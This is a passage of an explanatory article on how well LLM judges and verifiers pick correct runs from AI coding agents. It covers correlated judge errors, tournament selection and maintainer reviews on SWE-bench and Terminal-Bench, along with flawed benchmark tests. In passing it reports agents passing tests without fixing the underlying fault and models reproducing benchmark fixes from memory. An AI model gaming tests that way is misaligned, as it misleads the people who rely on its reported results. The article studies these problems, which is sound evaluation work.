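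Majority voting would help only if the judges made their mistakes independently, and they don't. In the MATH-500 experiment, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight LLM judges, so a majority vote would accept them. Raising the number of judge calls per answer from one to nine hardly changed the share of problems solved. It increased the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%.

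On GPQA the judges' mistakes were less uniform. Voting over nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Under Iyengar's general condition, extra votes raise the precision limit if they lower the ratio of f to t, and otherwise leave it unchanged or lower it. Voting reinforces the majority verdict, so the result depends on whether most judges accept the typical wrong answer.

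Statisticians describe such overlap with an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This equals n when ρ = 0, and with any positive ρ it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the user adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges that had to choose the better of two responses. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

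Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although they came from three different companies, they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled this effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was still slightly less accurate than the three strong judges, because weak judges' votes are more independent but also more often wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict accuracy.

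Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that judges shared many of their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Reweighting the votes, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. The human annotators had disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

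Unanimous votes were more reliable. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. A system that abstained whenever the judges disagreed would be much more precise, but it would send two thirds of the items back to people and still be wrong on one in eleven of the rest.

None of these experiments used long agent runs, which give judges much more evidence to disagree about. But the overlap was large on several kinds of question and in both weak and strong models, so it is unsafe to assume that approval from five judges is much more reliable than approval from one.

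### When does one model verify another well?

The judge can also make some of the same errors as the agent it is checking. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it may misunderstand it the same way while checking the solution.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which is the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's own success rate. This is more useful than the verifier's accuracy. If a model solves 90% of its problems, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, and its gain is zero. In the notation used here, the gain on one task is

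a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

so a verifier adds something only if it accepts correct runs more often than wrong ones. The researchers also let solvers try up to ten times until a verifier accepted an answer, and the improvement closely tracked the predicted gain.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from having another model in the same family check them, and most from having a model in a different family do so. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Additional training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have less to gain from checking their answers again because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73%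 by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Gains also varied by subject, and were largest for mathematics and logic puzzles and smallest for questions that depend on recalling facts. Checking a Sudoku solution takes much less work than finding it, but a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognize it in an answer.

Choosing a judge from a different company than the agent is a sensible default, but the evidence for it comes from open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues compared, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Hossain and colleagues compared judges with each other and not with the model whose work they were judging. Still, the fact that a judge comes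 from a different company is weak evidence that it will make different mistakes.

### How can a user choose the settings?

The best number of runs, the best cutoff for the score and the value of a second judge all depend on p, t and f, which differ between agents, verifiers and kinds of task, so a user has to measure them. Iyengar proposes a method, SPLIT, that starts with a pilot on a sample of tasks. The agent typically runs each task 8 to 64 times, the verifier assesses each run, and a trusted source labels it as correct or wrong. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how the three rates vary from task to task. It then applies the success formula to every combination of settings within the budget and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

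In tests on mathematics, science questions and code, the best version of SPLIT for each problem scored within 0.65 points of the settings that proved best on new tasks. Each simple rule failed on at least one test. For instance, using a single judge call per answer was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

The pilot has to record how the rates vary across tasks, because averages can mislead. On GPQA, the judges' t and f rose or fell together as question difficulty changed. When SPLIT used one average t and one average f for all GPQA questions, it predicted that nine judge calls would add 10 points with 64 attempts per question. With separate rates for each pilot question, it predicted a gain of 4.6 points, close to the actual 4.8.

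One test used a coding agent and an LLM judge that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With only one run per issue, withholding patches rated below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second run to replace them. SPLIT chose no cutoff for one run, a lenient cutoff for two runs, and a stricter cutoff for four or more.

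That choice follows from giving no credit for abstentions. Without a cutoff, the user would have received 67.5 wrong patches for every 100 issues. The shop would probably prefer the strict cutoff even with a single run. Its developer could use the same pilot but score the settings as Stroebl and colleagues did, penalizing each wrong delivery but not returned tasks.

Labelling the runs takes the most work. For programming exercises, a larger set of hidden tests can supply the labels, but for most work somebody has to examine the runs. The number of labels needed depends on the reliability the user wants to establish. If 300 randomly chosen accepted runs contain no errors, the user can be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%. Showing directly that the false-acceptance rate f is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 wrong runs with no false acceptances.

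Smaller audits leave a lot of doubt about a verifier's precision. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a way to generate training data for computer-use agents, includes an audit of 100 runs that an LLM verifier had passed. Human annotators, who didn't know the verifier's verdicts, judged 87 of them successful, which puts the true precision between 79% and 92%. Most of the other 13 were borderline.

If the agent does thousands of similar tasks, an audit is still much less work than reading every run. But its result applies only to the agent and the kinds of task it covered. The verifier's error rates can change with a new model, partly because stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed tests more often, so each upgrade requires new labels.

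## How well do verifiers pick working runs from coding agents?

Researchers test verifiers on coding agents by giving them several runs of the same task and counting how often they pick a correct one. Most of these evaluations use SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues, or Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, such as rewriting a slow database query. Each benchmark has hidden tests that decide whether a run is correct, though passing them doesn't guarantee that the code is usable. The earlier coverage figures assumed a verifier that could run those tests. Real verifiers have to choose without them, because a newly reported bug has no ready-made test.

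A simple way to measure the quality of the choice is the share of the gap closed:

share of gap closed = (selected − single) / (coverage − single)

Here "single" is the average success rate of one run, and "selected" is the success rate of the runs that the verifier picks. If an agent solves 60% of tasks in one run and 80% at least once in eight runs, a verifier whose picks are correct on 70% of tasks closes half the gap. The share of the gap closed is zero for random picks, 100% for a perfect verifier, and negative for one that picks wrong runs more often than chance.

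This measure allows comparison of verifiers that worked with different agents, but it is a poor guide to reliability. In the example, 30% of the delivered runs are still wrong. Coverage also rises with the number of runs, so a share measured with three runs isn't strictly comparable to one measured with 16.

### How can a program choose a patch?

The simplest method is to run the project's existing tests. In the shop example, these would reject the patch that breaks the checkout page. But they probably don't cover the double charge, since that bug reached customers. In that case, the two patches that leave the double charge in place would pass along with the two correct ones, and so would an empty patch. Existing tests mostly show that a patch hasn't broken anything, so some other check is needed to show that it fixes the bug.

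CodeMonkeys, a system from 2025, has the model write tests for choosing among its own patches. In each run, the agent drafts a patch and a script to test it, runs the script, and revises both. The system then runs the scripts on all the candidate patches and keeps the patches that pass the most scripts. In a last round, the model can write more tests to distinguish these patches before it picks one. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one candidate patch was correct for 69.8% of the issues, and the system picked a correct one for 57.4%. Running the system on the whole benchmark cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue.

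Voting works only if most of the scripts test for the right behavior. If the agent misreads the issue in most of its runs, most of the scripts will favor a wrong patch. The majority can be wrong even when answers are short and easy to compare. On the MATH problems from the repeated-sampling experiment, Iyengar found that a majority vote over the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped improving near 43%, while coverage reached 98%.

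SWE-RM, a reward model, scores patches based on the issue and the agent's work, without running any code. Users don't have to set up a working copy of each project, but the model has to infer what a test would show directly. The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) also runs no code, but it predicts the report that a test run would produce and bases its judgment on that report.

R2E-Gym, another system from 2025, combines tests with a reward model because the two fail in different ways. Many generated tests give the same result for correct and wrong patches, while style can bias a reward model's scores. Either method alone raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 34.4% to about 42–43%. Using both, with 26 runs per issue, raised it to 51%.

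### What changes when the verifier compares runs?

Comparing whole runs is difficult because they are long, and much of their text consists of repeated terminal output and dead ends. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, therefore have the model compare summaries:

1. The agent makes 16 independent runs.
2. The same model condenses each run into a structured summary of its main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures.
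3. The model compares the summaries in pairs. It votes eight times on each pair, and the run with more votes advances.
4. After four rounds, one run is left, and the system delivers it.

Picking one of 16 runs by tournament takes 15 comparisons and 120 votes per task. Comparing summaries of the runs led to better choices than comparing the full logs, especially in the last round, where the remaining runs are hard to tell apart. Comparing two summaries at a time also worked better than showing the model four, eight or all 16 at once. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tournament raised the success rate from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench.

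Ties are another difficulty, because an LLM judge that rates each run with a single number often gives two runs the same one. This happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible rating before it writes one. The method averages 20 possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities, so a judge that puts most of the probability on 14 and 15 can give a run 14.3. It then averages over repeated judgments and over three criteria: whether the run meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors.

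In one of their examples, two runs had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Both produced a faster query. The correct run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs, while the other never checked its query against the real database. Over 100 judgments, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The weighted average over 20 ratings preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times if it had broken its ties by coin toss, so the extra detail helped, but it also turned some ties into preferences for the wrong run.

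The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of runs. Kwok and colleagues compare each run with two others, select the leaders as "pivots", and compare the remaining runs only with the pivots. With 20 runs and two pivots, this takes 57 comparisons instead of 190. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of open models, describes a similar procedure in which the model checks its own runs. Picking among three runs raised the model's score by 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

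### Can a verifier find the mistake itself?

A verifier might choose better if it could find the step at which a run goes wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first mistake in agents' runs from software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Such a run can continue for dozens of sensible-looking steps, which gives a judge many reasons to approve it. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs.

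The researchers then used the labels to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that located mistakes better than the much larger judges. When Scout picked among an agent's candidate runs, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. The candidates came from agents far larger than Scout, so the 90.2% reflects those agents' abilities as well as Scout's selection. On BixBench, which tests biological data analysis, a field Scout's training didn't cover, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

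The judge can also be an agent that opens files and inspects what a run produced. In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge written instructions for planning its inspection, recording its findings and basing its verdict on that record. An automated process revised the instructions based on the judge's errors on other tasks. The test set has 203 runs of 14 tasks from nine fields, including software engineering, finance and robotics.

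### How much of the gap do verifiers close?

The table puts these results together. A dash marks a missing value.

| Verifier | Agent and benchmark | Runs | Single | Coverage | Selected | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | SWE-bench Verified | — | — | 69.8% | 57.4% | — |
| R2E-Gym, both methods | R2E-Gym 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 26 | 34.4% | — | 51.0% | — |
| SWE-RM | Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | — | — | 61.6% | — |
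| SWE-RM | Qwen 3.6 27B, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | — | — | 67.6% | — |
| *SWE-World* | SWT-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 55.0% | — | 68.2% | — |
| Kim and colleagues, one tournament | Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 67.4% | 83.4% | 73.6% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, one tournament | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 16 | 40.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 53% |
| Kim and colleagues, two rounds | Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 32 | 70.9% | 85.4%* | 77.6% | 46%* |
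| Kim and colleagues, two rounds | Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32 | 46.9% | 70.5%* | 59.1% | 52%* |
| Kwok and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Three models, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 25% |
| Scout | Larger agents, Terminal-Bench | — | 81.8% | — | 90.2% | — |
| Scout | Larger agents, SWE-bench | — | 75.6% | — | 78.0% | — |
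| Han and colleagues, revised judge | 14 tasks from nine fields | 10 | 22.9% | — | 45.5% | at least 29% |
| Han and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 14 tasks from nine fields | 10 | 22.9% | — | 22.3% | below 0 |
| Iyengar, fixed cutoff | R2E-Gym 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 25.1% | no gap |

*Coverage of the first 16 runs only.

On coding tasks where the effect of selection alone can be calculated, verifiers achieve between 25% and 53% of the gain that a perfect pick would bring over a random one. That can amount to only a few tasks. With GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, perfect selection would have gained about eight tasks out of 89, and the verifier gained three.

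The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In the three-model result, the 76.1% baseline is the average for one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so using a verifier to choose among the three runs gained 1.4 points over running that model every time.

The share of wrong deliveries matters more to someone who wants dependable work. Selection and a second round of runs lowered it from 29.1% to 22.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a reduction of less than a quarter. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, it fell from 16.9% to 13.5%. Scout did best, with a drop from 18.2% to 9.8% on Terminal-Bench.

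*SWE-World* tested three verifiers on runs by the same agent and found large differences between them. With eight runs per issue, its own verifier added 13.2 points to the single-run rate. The R2E-Gym verifier added 4.4 points, and the one from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent project, added 4.6. SWE-World's verifier may have done better partly because it was a better fit for the agent's runs, since both come from the same project.

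The share may be higher for work with short answers. On a subset of BrowseComp, where an agent has to search the web for a fact, Nemotron's procedure closed about 70% of the gap with three runs.

### What does the second round add?

The Claude Opus 4.5 results come from more than selection. Kim and colleagues stop the first tournament when four runs are left and give their summaries to the agent. The agent then makes 16 new runs from a fresh copy of the files, and a second tournament picks among those. The new runs aren't independent attempts, because each one starts with the summaries of earlier runs.

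The advice helps when it's good. On SWE-bench Verified, 99.2% of the new runs succeeded when all four finalists were correct, compared with 0.1% when none was. Part of that difference arises because easy issues produce more correct finalists. But the second round also seems to carry forward the first tournament's mistakes. No first-round run had solved 73 of the 500 issues, while 81 issues had no correct finalist, so the tournament eliminated every correct run on at least eight. After the second round, 94 issues had no correct run, so coverage had fallen from 85.4% to 81.2%.

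The average run still improved, because the agent now solved many issues in every run that it had previously solved in only some. The number of issues solved in all 16 runs rose from 209 to 350. The second set of runs alone brought the success rate to 76.0%, and the final tournament added only 1.6 points, closing 30% of the remaining gap. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tournament added 0.4 points and closed 8% of the gap.

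A second round can also solve tasks that the first never did, as happened for Claude Opus 4.5 with one issue on SWE-bench Verified and five tasks on Terminal-Bench. The first round's coverage is therefore not a strict upper limit for the two-round system, and the shares of 46% and 52% in the table are only a rough guide.

### Why do verifiers pick wrong runs?

In *SkillTV-Bench*, having a GPT-5.2 judge pick from ten runs per task did not improve the success rate. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time, and the runs the judge picked succeeded 22.3% of the time, a difference too small to show that the judge was worse than chance. The reported scores imply that it accepted about 47% of the correct runs and 51% of the wrong ones.

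Other judges in the same test did gain from extra runs, up to a point. A majority vote of three models and the agent judge without written instructions both did best with five runs and then declined. With ten runs, the agent judge's success rate was 33.9% without instructions, 30.4% with the first version of the instructions, and 45.5% with the revised version. The revised judge was still a weak filter, since it accepted 71 of the 156 wrong runs, or nearly half, compared with 105 without instructions. A judge that rejected every run would have been right on 77% of the test set, while the revised judge was right on 59%.

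*SkillTV-Bench* may make verifiers look worse than they would in ordinary use. Han and colleagues kept only tasks with both successful and failed runs, because a verifier's choice makes no difference when all runs succeed or all fail. Every task therefore has at least one successful run, so coverage over all the stored runs is 100%. Coverage over ten of them can't be higher, so the table lists 29% as the minimum share of the gap that the revised judge closed.

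More runs don't always help on SWE-bench either. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compared selection among four runs with selection among eight. With SWE-RM as the verifier, the success rate fell from 62.2% to 61.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and rose from 66.2% to 67.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. With a critic model from OpenHands, the rate moved by 0.2 points in either direction. It changed just as little with a judge that graded patches against a checklist, probably because the judge often gave several runs the same top score. These ties occurred on 57% of the issues for one agent and 89% for the other.

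Extra runs are hard to use, probably because the obvious failures drop out early in the tournament and the wrong runs that remain look convincing. The model's choice affects the result only when a pair contains one correct and one wrong run. In its first tournament on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct run in 69% of such pairs in the opening round and 56% in the last, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

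When only one of 16 runs solves an issue, that run has to win four comparisons in a row to be picked. If the measured accuracy of each round applied to it, it would be picked about 16% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Later attempts raise coverage through rare successes like this one, so the verifier is most likely to miss the successes that the user made the extra runs to find.

Across four models, the judges chose correctly in 78–82% of mixed pairs on Terminal-Bench in the first tournament, compared with 61–67% on SWE-bench Verified. Kim and colleagues suggest that terminal tasks leave clearer evidence, because a command's output often shows whether it worked. On SWE-bench, the judge has to predict from a summary whether a small code change will pass hidden tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst there, choosing correctly in only 48% of mixed pairs after the second round.

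Iyengar's SWE-bench data show a different failure, caused by how the score was used. The fixed cutoff that lowered single-run success from 32.5% to 25.1% rejected about 23% of the correct patches. The same scores were useful for ranking patches. With two or more runs, delivering the highest-scoring patch solved more issues than any of the three fixed cutoffs tested, and with 16 runs it beat the best cutoff by 4.4 points.

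### Does the shortfall come from coverage or from selection?

No system in the table comes close to 99%. The highest result is Scout's 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and the best on SWE-bench Verified is 78.2%. When a system delivers a run for every task, a delivered run is wrong either because no run was correct or because the verifier passed over a correct one. For results that come from selection alone, coverage and the selected rate are enough to calculate how many errors had each cause.

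| Result | No run was correct | Verifier missed a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys, SWE-bench Verified | 30.2% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 16.6% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| Three models, SWE-bench Verified | 15.6% | 6.2% |

In every row, most of the shortfall comes from coverage. A perfect verifier would have raised GPT-5.5 from 86.5% to 92.1%, still well below 99%.

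Using more agents can raise coverage further. Kwok and colleagues report that all but one of the Terminal-Bench tasks (98.9%) are solved by at least one run on the leaderboard. A verifier that chose reliably from that pool would bring the system close to 99%. But nobody has shown that a verifier can do this, and the pool includes runs by weaker agents, which give the verifier more wrong runs to reject. Coverage is lower on SWE-bench Verified, at 94.8%, because 175 systems all failed on the same 26 issues. Each of 67 issues, including those 26, was solved by fewer than 5% of the systems, so a verifier would often have to find one correct patch among dozens of wrong ones.

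The results above measure the share of tasks solved. Someone who wants to use results without reading them needs high precision, meaning that few of the delivered results are wrong. By that measure, every wrong result is a verifier error, because the verifier should abstain when no run is correct. With a perfect verifier, CodeMonkeys would have delivered correct patches for 69.8% of the issues and nothing for the rest. Its actual success rate implies that up to 42.6% of the issues ended with a wrong patch.

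Tournaments are badly suited to abstention because they always produce a winner, even among 16 wrong runs, and the winner's score may not show that every run was wrong. In the formula that Kwok and colleagues use, the strongest possible preference for one run over another is 73%, and the average over a full set of comparisons is 50% whether the runs are good or bad. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied their method to 180 runs from 36 tasks that each had both correct and wrong runs, and 139 of the 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores that close together can still rank runs, but they give a user little basis for choosing a cutoff.

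A verifier that scores each patch separately is easier to combine with a cutoff. In Iyengar's data, a randomly chosen correct patch scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, and 75% of the time when both patches were for the same issue. The first figure is higher because patches for easy issues tend to get higher scores. That tendency helps in deciding which issues to return a patch for, but not in choosing among patches for one issue.

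A stricter cutoff probably doesn't help enough. If the scores of correct and wrong patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and a correct patch outscores a wrong one 79% of the time, then a cutoff strict enough to reject 90% of the correct patches would still accept about 0.8% of the wrong ones. Because that agent is right in only 32.5% of its runs, about one in seven accepted patches would be wrong. The result could be better if high scores separate correct patches from wrong ones more sharply than bell curves predict, or if a stronger agent produced a larger share of correct patches.

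## Does a run that passes the verifier do what was wanted?

The success rates in the last section count a run as correct if it passes a benchmark's hidden tests. The shop's developer also wants a patch she can maintain. A patch can stop the double charge and pass every test, yet copy the whole shipping calculation into a second file that later updates are likely to miss. Her tests may also be wrong and reject a good patch, and an agent can sometimes pass a test without fixing the underlying fault. Even a verifier that predicted the hidden test results perfectly would not solve these problems.

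### What do the tests leave out?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents wrote for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it. Two maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

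The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They worked with old versions of the code, where the projects' automatic checks no longer ran, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to count missing tests against a patch, which favored the agents.

Maintainers would have merged only about half of the agents' patches that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. To measure that strictness, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. Without the adjustment, the difference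 is 35 points, and the maintainers' acceptance rates are between a third and a half of the test pass rates.

If "correct" means that a maintainer would merge the patch, then even the hidden tests have a precision of about one half as a verifier. More runs don't raise that figure on a given task, because the precision limit applies to this standard too.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so their decisions are a noisy standard, and an automated check shouldn't have to match every one of them. Many of the rejections concerned finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. But when METR counted every patch that met this lower threshold as a success, the agents' scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

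The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Better tests could have caught most of those. Other patches worked but were rejected for code quality, because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. As models improved, quality accounted for a larger share of the rejections. Claude Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models of its time.

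METR also fitted its usual time-horizon curve to these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both estimates are uncertain because most SWE-bench issues take a similar, short time to fix, but the difference is large.

The result is limited evidence of what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the pytest figure may reflect one person's taste. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates rise more slowly than test scores,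 but the effect shrinks when the sample includes only the leading model of each period.

In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then inspected 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge.

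| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Four patches are too few to establish this, but it would make sense if the tests only measure behavior. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken. By that estimate, the agent saves most of the labor, but somebody still has to read the patch to finish it. The estimates are rough and come from METR's staff, who don't maintain either project.

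These projects are also unusually demanding, with hundreds of contributors who depend on consistent documentation and style. A script that one person will use for a week doesn't need either, so passing good tests may be all that its user wants.

Some of what the agent left out is easy to check automatically. Programs that detect formatting and type errors have existed for decades, and a user can add them to the verifier. Readability and design are harder to check automatically.

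### Can a program grade like a maintainer?

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn maintainers' standards into automatic checks. They work at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers also decided which requirements are blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one, and which are merely desirable.

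Ordinary tests check what the patch does, and the project's own tools check its formatting. Several other checks go further:

- The agent's own tests run against the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug.
- Limits on the number of changed lines, and on the files a patch may touch, catch unnecessary rewriting.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because it calls a function something else.
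- A language model compares the patch with written instructions about style and design.

When two patches both pass the ordinary tests, the choice between them is left to chance, and a size limit can help make it. In the shop example, a limit of 20 lines would have kept the four-line patch and rejected the one that rewrote the shipping module, regardless of the tie rule.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the same place. The output is the same as if the function had printed every line, so behavioral tests can't detect the problem. But if somebody later changes the function, for example to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had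 made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

The benchmark's second version came out in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks require larger changes than before, have 43% more blockers, and put more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, the agent should find and fix both instances. Cognition deliberately keeps the requests informal to test whether an agent can infer what the user would want.

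The best score at release was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A run that fails any blocker scores zero, and other runs earn partial credit for the remaining criteria, so the share of runs that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score, and probably somewhat higher. The developers picked difficult tasks, so the scores don't imply that half of all patches by current agents are unusable. But the problem that METR measured in older models persists in better ones.

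The standard is also higher than the one human reviewers applied. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because closer inspection repeatedly revealed faults in the original. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

### What if the tests are wrong?

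All this assumes that a patch that fails the tests is incorrect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined that assumption by auditing the 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of cases, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer happened to choose. A patch that fulfills the request but gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not part of the request. An issue in the mathematics library SymPy describes one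 missing solution to an equation, but the original developer fixed two other bugs in the same change, and the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The flawed issues make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the issues were flawed, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed". METR's maintainers had also found a lower rate. They looked at a few patches that failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid ones on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's result is compatible with METR's because OpenAI searched among issues where a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to turn up, and METR's 27 issues were not a random sample either.

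On an issue like the `get_annotation` one, the true-accept rate is close to zero, so extra runs are wasted. Bad tests are probably why no agent has solved some of the issues, so agents may be better than their coverage suggests. But the maintainers' rejections suggest that agents may be worse. The two errors don't cancel out for a user, who loses some good patches and also receives some bad ones.

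GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the request doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes for a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or issue texts from memory. A pass on such a task shows that the model has seen the answer, which doesn't help it fix a newly reported bug.

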